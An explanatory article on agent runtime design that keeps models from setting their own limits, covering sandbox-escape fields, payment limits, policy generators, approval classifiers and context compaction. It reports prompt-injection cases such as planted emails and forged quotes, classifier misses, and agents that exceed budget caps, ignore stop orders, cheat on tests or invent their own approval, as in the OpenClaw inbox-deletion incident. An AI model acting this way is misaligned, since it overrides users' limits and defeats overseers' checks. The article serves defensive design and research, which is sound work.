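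None of these studies tested an approval flag, but one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments comes close. They paused a DeepSeek model on the last page before the booking and asked it whether the action should go ahead. This lowered the rate of harmful bookings by only 5 percentage points without reasoning and 12 with it. The model answered "stop" in 29 to 45 per cent of harmful tasks when the client's record was on the current page, but in only 2 to 14 per cent when it had read the relevant fact in an email several screens earlier. A model fills in an approval flag under similar conditions, in the middle of a task and often with the important fact far back in the text.

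*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the cause. The researchers altered the internal state of three open-weight models to make them more likely to judge that an action should be blocked. The models' judgement shifted strongly, but their preference for the action moved only 1 to 4 per cent as much as when the researchers targeted the action directly. Information about the danger was still present in the models' internal state when they chose, so they had not simply lost that information. The three models have only 24 to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers measured which action a model preferred, not what it did over a whole task. Larger models may well connect judgement and action better, as the low rates for Claude and GPT suggest.

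### Two agents with the same switch

Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files and websites a command can reach. Some programs do not work under those limits, so the shell tool's schema has a field called dangerouslyDisableSandbox. When a command fails in the sandbox, the model may retry it with this field set.

According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, such a call goes through the normal permission flow, in which the user has to approve it. An operator who wants no exceptions can change the allowUnsandboxedCommands setting so that the runtime ignores the field.

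OpenClaude, an open-source coding agent that works with models from several providers, had a field and a setting with the same names. Before version 0.5.1, its runtime left the sandbox off if the field was set and the setting allowed it, which it did by default. Unless someone had changed that default, the model could leave the sandbox by filling in the field. OSV's *OpenClaude* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-42074, explains that a steered model could run any command on the user's machine this way. GitLab rates the flaw at 9.8 out of 10. A copy of the advisory published by Miggo points out that, under the project's own trust model, developers were not supposed to trust the language model.

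Let q = 1 if the model sets the field, o = 1 if the operator's setting permits exceptions, and u = 1 if somebody other than the model approves this particular command. A command leaves the sandbox when

q = o = u = 1 in Claude Code's normal flow, and q = o = 1 in OpenClaude before the fix.

Both products default to o = 1, so they differ in u. Without u, the second condition reduces to q = 1, which the model can always satisfy. When u is included, setting q only makes a request, and someone must agree before it takes effect, however often a steered model sets the field.

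As a general rule, a model may use a switch to request an exception but not to grant one. Putting a warning in the field's name doesn't enforce this, because the model can ignore the warning.

The rule also shows where Claude Code's own protection becomes thinner. By October 2026, what happened to a request depended on the permission mode that the user had chosen, as Anthropic explains:

| Permission mode | What happens when the model asks to leave the sandbox |
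|---|---|
| Manual, or accepting edits automatically | The user sees a prompt |
| Auto | A separate classifier model evaluates the command |
| Don't ask | The runtime refuses |
| Bypass permissions | The command runs without a prompt |

In the last mode, the user has granted every exception in advance, so u is always 1. The field alone then determines the outcome, as it did in OpenClaude, but here someone chose that arrangement.

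An allow rule has the same effect for the commands it matches. A user who lets the agent run a download program without asking may be thinking of the sandbox, where the program can reach only permitted sites, but the rule also approves the program outside the sandbox. Users can prevent this with a rule on the field itself, which triggers a prompt whenever the model sets the field, even in the bypass mode, and takes precedence over any allow rule.

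Another way to apply the rule is to make exceptions unavailable until the operator enables them. OpenClaw's shell tool has a field that lets the model ask to run a command outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* explains that the request works only if the operator has enabled such access for the session. The schema also lists only the places where the session's policy permits commands to run, so the model does not normally see the others. The runtime also rejects any call that names a forbidden place, which is necessary because a model can write an option that the schema omits.

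### Numbers that replace the operator's

The same OpenClaw tool has a timeout field, which sets how many seconds a command can run before the runtime stops it. The default is 1,800 seconds, which the operator can change. A value the model supplies overrides the operator's setting for that call, and a value of zero turns the timeout off.

This is reasonable if the timeout exists only to clean up stuck commands. The model may know that a build takes two hours, or that a server should stay up until someone stops it. But the model can remove the configured timeout, which makes it a default rather than a limit, so an operator can't rely on it to cap the cost of a rented machine.

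A runtime can accept a number from the model and still enforce the operator's limit by using the smaller of the two:

effective limit = min(operator's limit, model's limit).

The model can then narrow the policy for one call but never widen it. For example, it can limit a quick test to 30 seconds, but a request for 7,200 seconds is still capped at 1,800.

If zero means "no timeout", a runtime that takes the smaller of 1,800 and 0 will switch the timeout off. It has to treat zero as infinity before it compares the numbers. Negative numbers and empty fields can cause the same mistake if the software gives them a special meaning.

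Telling the model to copy the operator's figure into a limit field works only if the model respects that figure, and models often do not. Zhou and colleagues ran a version of their test with budget and entitlement caps in place of safety limits. When a cap appeared only on a page, a DeepSeek model exceeded it in every run without reasoning and in 93 per cent of runs with it. When the user stated the cap in the instruction, the model still exceeded it in 61 per cent of runs without reasoning and 39 per cent with it. Those agents were not filling in a limit field, and other models may do better.

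### The payment tool, rewritten

The purchasing agent's payment tool could have a field of each kind. Suppose that its first version lets the model state the limit, declare a payment low-risk so that nobody reviews it, and skip the limit in urgent cases. The company can keep the useful part of each field and take the decision away from the model:

| First version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Supplier's name and account number | Supplier's identifier, with which the runtime finds the account in the company's records |
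| Amount | Amount |
| Limit | No field; the runtime reads €500 from the operator's settings |
| "Low risk": yes skips the review | "Please review": yes adds a review, no changes nothing |
| "Urgent": yes skips the limit | Reason for an exception, which the runtime shows to the finance manager |

Programmers call the change to the limit binding an argument. The original function f(a, L) accepts a payment of a euros if a ≤ L. The runtime fixes L at 500 and offers the model only

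g(a) = f(a, 500),

so the model can no longer choose the limit. The payment code itself can stay as it was. It still receives two numbers, but the second now comes from the runtime.

To pay €2,000 for a replacement printer, the model submits the supplier, the amount and a reason. The runtime finds that the amount exceeds the €500 limit and holds the payment. It sends the finance manager the amount and the supplier's name from the company's records, along with the model's reason, which a steered model could have made up. If the manager agrees, the runtime records an approval for one payment of €2,000 to that supplier. A later call for €2,500 does not match the approval and needs a new one.

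Even if the schema has no limit field, the model can still include a field called "limit" in its call, and a model or attacker that has read the tool's source code will know the name. If the runtime starts with its own values and then copies the model's arguments over them, the model's limit replaces the €500. The model can then set its own limit again, although the schema looks correct. The runtime should refuse any call with a field that the schema does not list, and fill in its own values last.

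The model still controls the amount, because deciding what to buy is the agent's job. The runtime would have to track the amount's provenance to catch a wrong value below the limit.

### When the model knows best

There is a good argument for letting the model rate its own commands. An allowlist matches a command's text, which often reveals little about its effect. A command that runs a project's tests may be harmless in one project and wipe a database in another, and the model can read the test script to find out. An allowlist will also interrupt the user over many harmless commands that nobody thought to include. Anthropic warns of approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving. If the model's rating removes the pointless prompts, users may look harder at the rest.

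The model's knowledge is worth using, but only in one direction: its rating may add a check and never remove one. Let p = 1 if the operator's policy requires approval for a command and r = 1 if the model asks for approval. The runtime should ask the user when

p = 1 or r = 1.

In the test example, the allowlist permits the command, so p = 0. The model reads the script, sees that it wipes a database, and sets r = 1, so the user gets a prompt that the allowlist alone would not have produced. If an attacker makes the model always set r = 0, the user still gets every prompt that the operator's policy requires. When r alone decides whether the user gets a prompt, as in Cline with automatic approval of safe commands, the same attack removes all the prompts.

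OpenClaw's shell tool has a field that lets the model choose when the runtime prompts the user for approval. According to OpenClaw, the model's choice can only make the operator's setting stricter. However, if the operator has turned approval prompts off, the runtime ignores the field in calls that start from a message in a chat app, so the model cannot add a check to those calls.

The evidence on risk recognition also supports using the rating this way, because the judgement did little inside the acting model but was useful once the runtime could act on it. Tang and colleagues added a reviewer, a separate call to the same model that could criticise and reject a proposed action but could not relax any rule. The reviewer and a step that first summarised the situation in abstract terms together raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the third test from 18 to 80 per cent. With only a long safety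 prompt, the pass rate was 55 per cent and helpfulness was about the same.

The drawback is that every harmless command missing from the allowlist triggers a prompt to the user, regardless of the model's confidence that it is safe. The model may also trigger too many prompts itself. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 without reasoning stopped before the booking in about a third of the harmless tasks. A steered model could also flag everything until the user stops reading the prompts.

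Operators can reduce the number of prompts in other ways, such as extending the allowlist as they see which commands recur, or handing some approvals to a second model, though an attacker may be able to steer that model too. A sandbox is often the better option. Claude Code has a mode that runs most sandboxed commands without asking, because the operating system limits the damage regardless of how the model assesses the command. The user then sees far fewer prompts, and many of the remaining ones are for commands that would run outside the sandbox.

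## Limits that a model works out from the task

Taking the limit field away from the model works only if the runtime has its own value to use. The €500 limit is easy to supply because the company sets it once for every payment. Other limits depend on the task. An assistant that answers a customer's complaint has to send an email, but one that summarises the morning's inbox doesn't. If the operator writes one policy for both, it has to allow sending, which gives the summarising assistant a permission that only an attacker would use.

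A separate policy for each task would solve this, but hardly anyone would write them all. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that users cannot list every permission in advance, because new sub-goals come up as the agent works, and that formal policy languages are too hard for most users. Many products let users write rules in plain language instead, but then the model being restricted also interprets the rules. Some designers therefore have a language model derive a formal policy from the user's request. Such models can omit rules. Wang and colleagues cite one rule generator with a recall of 70.96 per cent, which means it missed nearly three in ten of the rules it should have written.

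How trustworthy an inferred limit is depends on what the model reads, when it reads it, and whether its output can widen an existing limit. No supplier could have influenced the €3,000 limit for furnishing an office if the model had read only the finance manager's request, but any of them could have pushed it up if the model had also read their quotes.

The effect of a bad figure then depends on how the runtime combines it with the operator's limits. Let A(P) be the set of calls that a policy P allows, R₀ the operator's policy and P the model's. A runtime that applies both allows

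A(R₀) ∩ A(P),

which never contains more than A(R₀), whatever the model writes. The inferred policy can then only narrow. But if the operator has set no limit on the matter, R₀ allows everything and P is the only protection.

### Conseca: a policy from trusted material only

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, restrict what the model that works out the limits can read. In their design, called Conseca, a planner works on the task and reads whatever it needs, including emails from strangers. When the user's request arrives, a separate model, the policy generator, writes a policy for that task from the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has declared trusted. Ordinary code then checks each of the planner's actions against the policy. The generator never reads the emails, so text in an email cannot change the policy.

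In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and reply to any that are urgent. The trusted context includes the usernames and email addresses on the system. The generator's rule allows the agent to send an email if

- the sender is Alice,
- the recipient's address is at work.com, and
- the subject contains "urgent".

Another rule forbids deleting emails. Each rule comes with a short reason, so that a person can check whether it makes sense.

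Of the three conditions, the one on the recipient protects Alice most. The model writes the subject line, so a steered model can always include the word "urgent". The recipient condition is still loose, because the published pattern only requires the address to contain "@work.com", as some addresses at other domains do. The code enforces the rule exactly as the generator wrote it, including any mistakes. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler language for conditions, since such patterns are easy to get wrong.

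They tried a prototype, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the planner, on 20 file and email tasks:

| Policy | Tasks completed, average of five trials | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

One test of Conseca for inappropriate actions used a planted email that asked for messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. A single planted email illustrates the idea but is little evidence of how Conseca would hold up against a determined attacker.

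The exception also shows a basic limitation. When a user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email requests, the generator has to write the policy without knowing what the email contains. A narrow guess blocks the work, and a wide one lets the sender of the email choose the action.

The trusted context is hard to keep clean. The prototype trusts the names of files and folders, but the agent can create files, so a name chosen by a steered agent during one task could reach the policy generator in the next.

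Conseca also checks actions one at a time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that a compromised planner could predict the policy and reach a harmful goal through steps that each look harmless. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the problem, giving the example that sending one email may be fine but sending a flood of them is not. They propose policies that cover sequences of actions.

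Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, now has a setting called enableConseca that uses a language model to write and enforce a policy based on the user's prompt. It is off by default.

### Progent: updates that may only narrow

A policy written before the task starts cannot account for what the agent learns along the way. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model update the policy during the task and uses a separate program to determine whether each update permits more actions.

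A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions on the arguments. Rules that forbid take precedence, and the runtime refuses any call that no rule covers. In the main example, the user asks an agent to do what Alice's weekly to-do email says:

1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
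2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for this. The change widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice. The model tightens the rule for posting to "allow send_slack_msg when to = alice". This narrows the policy, and the runtime applies it at once.
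4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing a rule that allows sending email, the runtime detects the widening and asks for approval.

Unlike Conseca's generator, the updating model reads material that an attacker may have written. Progent limits this a little by first asking a model whether an update is needed, without showing it the tool's result. But the model that writes the new policy does see the result, so the real protection is the comparison afterwards. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

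A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and a widening otherwise. To find out, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P refuses, and if there is none, the update is a narrowing. Replacing "to = alice" with "to = bob" counts as a widening, even though the new rule allows no more calls than the old one, because a message to Bob was previously forbidden.

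Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. It holds however badly the updating model behaves, because a fooled model can only request a larger set.

In tests with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, another benchmark. The agents completed about as many of their assigned tasks as before.

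These figures do not measure the solver's benefit, however. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having the system approve every widening automatically, so the check never stopped anything. Most of the improvement came from the initial policy, which on its own reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 per cent. Refusing every widening gave somewhat better security than approving every one, and having a person review the initial policy and each widening reduced the rate to zero. Only 6 per cent of updates were widenings, so the reviewer had few to consider.

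Monotonic confinement also leaves the initial policy unchecked, since there is no earlier policy to compare it with. If a vague request leads the model to write a wide one, each later policy can be narrower and still too wide. Progent therefore lets operators add fixed rules, which the runtime checks before the model's policy. How the operator phrases these rules matters a great deal. The company could write its limit in either of two ways:

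- forbid pay when not (amount ≤ 500)
- allow pay when amount ≤ 500

The model's policy can permit a payment of €2,000 under the "allow" rule but not under the "forbid" rule. A €2,000 payment doesn't match the "allow" rule, and Progent applies the model's policy to any call that the fixed rules neither allow nor forbid. The "allow" rule also lets every payment up to €500 through without checking the model's policy, so the model could not tighten the limit for a particular task.

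Narrowing can also do harm, although Shi and colleagues treat it as safe because it only removes permissions. Suppose the policy lets the purchasing agent pay any supplier up to €500, and a forged quote leads the updating model to identify the attacker as the order's payee. The model restricts payments to the attacker's account, and the runtime applies the change without asking because it is a narrowing. The agent gains no permission, since it could already pay the attacker, but it can no longer pay the real supplier. When it tries, Progent's standard refusal message tells it to try other arguments. A fixed rule that forbids payments to anyone outside the company's vendor records would prevent this, and so would a rule about where the account number may come from.

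### Auto mode: a second model as the approver

Progent lets the operator decide who approves a widening of the limits. The user could do so, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of its permission prompts. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, takes over from the user and decides whether the user has authorised each risky action. Its prompt is fixed except for slots where the operator can list trusted services, kinds of action to block, and exceptions.

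Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code allows read-only tools, edits to files in the project, and commands that match the user's narrower allow rules. When auto mode starts, it drops broad rules, such as one that allows every shell command, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the classifier.

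Claude Code shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's other text because the agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something. It withholds tool output because prompt injections arrive through it. A separate program scans that output and warns the agent about suspected injections.

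The drawback is that the classifier cannot tell where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. Anthropic describes a case in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The classifier is supposed to block such guesses. When Anthropic tested including the agent's text and tool output, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, where the agent means to help but exceeds what the user authorised. When given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

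This arrangement depends on the user's messages coming from the user. When an agent hands part of its work to a subagent, it writes the subagent's instructions. These take the place of the user's message, so anything the first agent asked for would look authorised. Claude Code therefore has the classifier check the handover, while the user's messages are still available for comparison.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check with reasoning then reconsiders whatever the quick one flagged. Anthropic published these error rates, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier:

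| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, in 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through some dangerous actions that the quick one caught. The 17 per cent is about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

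In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the history of the changes on the server. A better sense of risk would not fix such errors, because the classifier inferred the wrong limit from the request. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts altogether, but not as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

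### Caper: approval after seeing the effects

A classifier can misjudge a command's effect from its text as easily as an allowlist can. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rebuild command that deletes only old build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

The Caper system runs an agent's command first and asks for approval afterwards. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command in the container with the network switched off, and records what happens. Ordinary software condenses the record into a report, at most eight kilobytes long, of effects such as changed files, secrets read and connections attempted. A model then compares these effects with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells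 the agent why.

Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an agent can cause harm while carrying out a development request. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks for does hidden damage, each paired with a harmless twin that has the same request and command. The results were as follows:

| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
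|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same approving model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's published figures are for its own model, so these results compare the two designs and do not measure the classifier Anthropic tested. Wu and colleagues built YoloFS-Ext around the weakness Caper addresses, so the smaller improvement on SABER, from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent, is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

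Further tests on YoloFS-Ext show why observation helps. An approver that read the whole conversation but no report blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins. Having it predict the command's effects from the files involved lowered harm to 3.9 per cent, but it blocked just as many twins. With a report of the observed effects, it blocked only 1.0 per cent, because the report showed that nothing bad had happened. The approving model still has to be good enough to use the report. With a weaker model, the report reduced false alarms but not harm.

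Caper's approver also reads shortened tool output, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier because of injections. The approver may not need that output. When it read only the command and the report, harm on YoloFS-Ext was 1.0 per cent and it blocked no twins. When it also had the conversation, harm was 7.8 per cent and it blocked 1.0 per cent of twins. This gives some support to Anthropic's choice. But almost no request would have justified the hidden damage in these tasks. If a user might want the files deleted, the approver has to know what the user asked for.

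Caper can undo changes only inside its container. A payment takes effect at a bank, so the purchasing agent's runtime cannot try one and then reverse it. A malicious tool could also behave differently once it detects the sandbox, and neither benchmark included an attacker that does this.

### Payment mandates: the agent drafts and a person signs

For payments, a person can instead approve the limit before the agent spends anything. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with mandates, which are digital records of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. The agent drafts the mandate. According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a "trusted surface" then shows it to the user and creates a signed version once the user agrees. This surface must be ordinary software with no language model. The businesses that handle the payment also use ordinary code to check the signed mandate.

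If the user is present, they approve the finished purchase. If not, they approve an open mandate with constraints, and the agent later signs a closed mandate for a particular purchase within those constraints. In a sample from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the open mandate allows the agent to pay one merchant up to $200 and expires after an hour, and the agent uses it to pay $199. AP2 also requires a business to treat any constraint it does not recognise as unmet.

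Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates version 0.2 to 28 April 2026. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, this version added payments without a human present, and the protocol now belongs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. FIDO working groups will continue the standardisation, according to AP2's site. On 28 July 2026, Lumar, which tracks such protocols, listed early pilots but no verified production deployment by a third party.

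The signature prevents the agent from overwriting the limit. If the agent changes $200 to $2,000, the signature no longer matches. AP2 also requires the agent's provider to keep its signing key where the agent cannot use it to sign the altered mandate. If the key is safe and the surface works properly, the signature proves that the user approved this mandate and that nobody has changed it since.

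The user's signature on an AP2 mandate does not prove that the limit was a good one, or show where it came from. An agent that has read an inflated quote may propose a maximum of $900 for something that costs $200, and the signature on that mandate will be just as valid. AP2 describes its mandates as proof of the user's intent, but "consent" would be more accurate. People may well read a payment screen more carefully than a coding prompt, but they still start from the agent's figure.

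AP2 also allows either the user to sign with their own digital credential or the agent's provider to sign after asking the user. If the provider signs, the merchant has only the provider's word that the user agreed.

The trusted surface has to show the user what they are signing. In AP2's sample request, the agent supplies the mandate and the text for the confirmation screen as separate items. Both give the price as $150, but a steered agent could make them differ. AP2 requires the surface to show the content of the mandate, so the surface must either generate the screen from the mandate or check that the two agree.

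An agent could also reuse an approval. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* tries to stop a shopping agent from using one approval for several purchases by forbidding it to present another open mandate unless the previous one was rejected. But the agent has to follow this rule itself, and the same specification treats it as "a potential attacker". The general duties of the businesses that check mandates don't include looking for earlier uses, so a $200 maximum per payment may not limit the total. A budget constraint is safer, because whoever checks it has to add up the earlier payments.

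A valid signature also does not show that the signer was entitled to set the limit. An employee could sign a mandate for €2,000 in good faith when the finance manager allows only €500. The payment tool therefore has to check both the mandate and the company's limit, and refuse any payment that exceeds either.

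## Limits kept in the conversation or in memory

A limit in a signed mandate stays the same throughout a task, but many limits are not recorded this way. For example, a user might type "ask me before you delete anything" into the chat, with no corresponding setting in the runtime. That limit works only while the text still reaches the model and the model follows it.

### How text leaves the conversation

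A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its context window, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the runtime sends the model the operator's standing instructions (the system message), the tool descriptions and the conversation so far, including every tool result. On a long task, this text outgrows the window. The runtime then compacts the conversation, usually by having a model write a summary that replaces the older text. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session.

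OpenClaw, for example, summarises older messages when a session nears the limit and keeps recent ones intact. Before summarising, it can have the model save notes to disk. These notes are part of the agent's long-term memory, which carries over to later sessions. OpenClaw's *Memory* describes this memory as plain text files in the agent's workspace: a daily log and an optional file of lasting notes, MEMORY.md.

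Because a model writes both the summary and the notes, a limit that exists only there is model-controlled, even if the user stated it clearly and nobody is attacking the agent. Suppose the finance manager tells the purchasing agent in the chat to ask before paying more than €500, and adds that the €2,000 printer is fine. The model can then do any of the following:

- drop the limit, with a summary that lists the open orders and leaves out the rule
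- weaken it, with a summary that says to check with the manager about large payments
- save a changed version, such as a note that the manager approves purchases up to €2,000

The third turns permission for one printer into a general limit four times as high. The payment tool will still refuse if it has its own €500 limit, but nothing will block the payment if the limit was only in the chat.

### The OpenClaw email incident

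In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox. According to Yue's posts, which Willison reproduces, the request ended with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue told it to stop three times in about two minutes, without effect, and had to run to the computer it was on to shut it down. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions readers who pointed out that OpenClaw treats a plain "stop" as a built-in command. Yue's messages were longer, so the runtime presumably passed them to the model as ordinary text.

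According to Yue, the agent had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this diagnosis to Yue. The published screenshot shows the deletions and the orders to stop, but not the compaction summary. Instructions to "be proactive" may also have been a cause. Yue had earlier removed such instructions from the agent's files but was unsure whether some remained, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports. The extent of the damage is also unclear, since Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails while the database describes only an attempt to delete them.

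An experiment similar to the incident makes Yue's explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and a similar request. They compacted each of 20 sessions once, then continued each session five times with a neutral prompt such as "Keep going". The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations afterwards. These were 28 of the 75 continuations whose summary had lost the instruction and 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it.

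When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. In one type of failure, the model itself wrote something resembling an approval and then acted on it. The deletion tool itself did not check for approval. Compaction accounts for much of the problem, but this model did not reliably follow the instruction even when it was intact.

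After the incident, Yue's agent apologised and saved a rule in MEMORY.md requiring it to get explicit approval before acting. The rule should now survive compaction, but the agent can rewrite that file, so the model still controls the limit.

### How often compaction loses a limit

Estimates of how many instructions survive when a conversation is summarised vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different instructions into long conversations and found that the summaries kept 17 per cent of them on average. The conditions were harsh, since most of the summarising models were small and they reduced about 100,000 tokens to several hundred. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of ordinary use, finding that in 44 real sessions with Claude Code, the next summary kept 81 per cent of 269 user instructions.

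Summaries dropped 36.8 per cent of the instructions about what to leave alone, but only 6.2 per cent of those about what to build. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include the prohibitions. An agent can also often recover the goal from the files it has already produced, but a prohibition may exist only in the chat.

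Repeated compaction makes this worse. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth omitted about two, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. However, the loss did not explain why agents cheated, because cheating began before the first compaction.

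Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured what agents do once a rule is no longer in their context. Each scenario stated a rule, such as a $100 limit on purchases, and later included a request that would break it. The seven models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, never broke a rule while it was fully visible in context. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30 per cent of runs. The rate rose by 43 percentage points for the spending limit but did not rise for the rule against disclosing a customer's social security number, which models tend to refuse to do anyway. A company's own limits are therefore most at risk, because a model has no other reason to keep to a figure such as $100.

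Rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summaries than on which model acted as the agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. An operator who uses a cheaper model to write the summaries may make a good agent more likely to break its limits.

The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was stored. In a test with three models, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which the runtime preserves. It raised them by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 when it was in a memory entry. Some products therefore reload certain files after compaction. According to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), Claude Code restores the project's main instruction file and the agent's automatic memory from disk. Reloading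 protects a rule from the summariser, but an agent that can edit the file can still change the rule.

### What it means for a policy to arrive intact

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, gives the requirement a name, policy-carriage integrity. It concerns the decision state, the text that the model receives immediately before it acts. Every policy that applies must be in that text, and it can fail to arrive intact in three ways:

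- **Eviction.** The policy is missing.
- **Weakening.** The policy is present in a form that permits more. "Delete artifacts only if verification succeeds" becomes "clean up artifacts when appropriate".
- **Misbinding.** The wording survives but now refers to something else, as when "this supplier" comes to mean a different supplier.

Santos-Grueiro calls a version of a policy sound if it forbids everything the original forbids. A weakened summary is not sound, because it allows actions the original forbids. A summary that forbids too much is sound but blocks legitimate work, which Santos-Grueiro counts as a separate drawback.

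The runtime has to include every policy that could apply to any action available for the request, because the model has not yet chosen which action to take. For example, a purchasing agent with a payment tool needs the payment limit in its context even while it is writing an email.

To test how policies fare, Santos-Grueiro took recorded runs from two systems for building agents. Microsoft's AutoGen supplied 1,672 moments at which a model was about to respond, from 90 customer-service tasks. OpenHands supplied 324, from only five programming sessions. For each, Santos-Grueiro calculated the pressure

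ρ = tokens of ordinary material / tokens of space available for it,

after subtracting the space for fixed instructions, tool descriptions and the model's answer. Above 1, the material does not fit.

The recorded runs never came close to that, with a maximum of 0.044 for AutoGen and 0.113 for OpenHands. Santos-Grueiro therefore replayed them under artificial pressure, with the policy either in a protected place, such as the system message, or in an early message of the ordinary history. The share of policies that arrived intact was as follows:

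| How the system shortens the history | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.5 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, limited buffer of messages | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| AutoGen, first and last messages | 43% | 26% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| AutoGen, limit on tokens | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, rolling removal | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summary | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
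| Policy in a protected place | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The OpenHands summary weakened the policy, and the other four methods removed it. Two settings that never shorten the history also kept the policy, but only by exceeding the available space. The replay used word counts, so it shows how each method treats a policy in a given position, not how well a particular model summarises. It also doesn't measure how often real agents run out of space or how often operators leave policies in the ordinary history.

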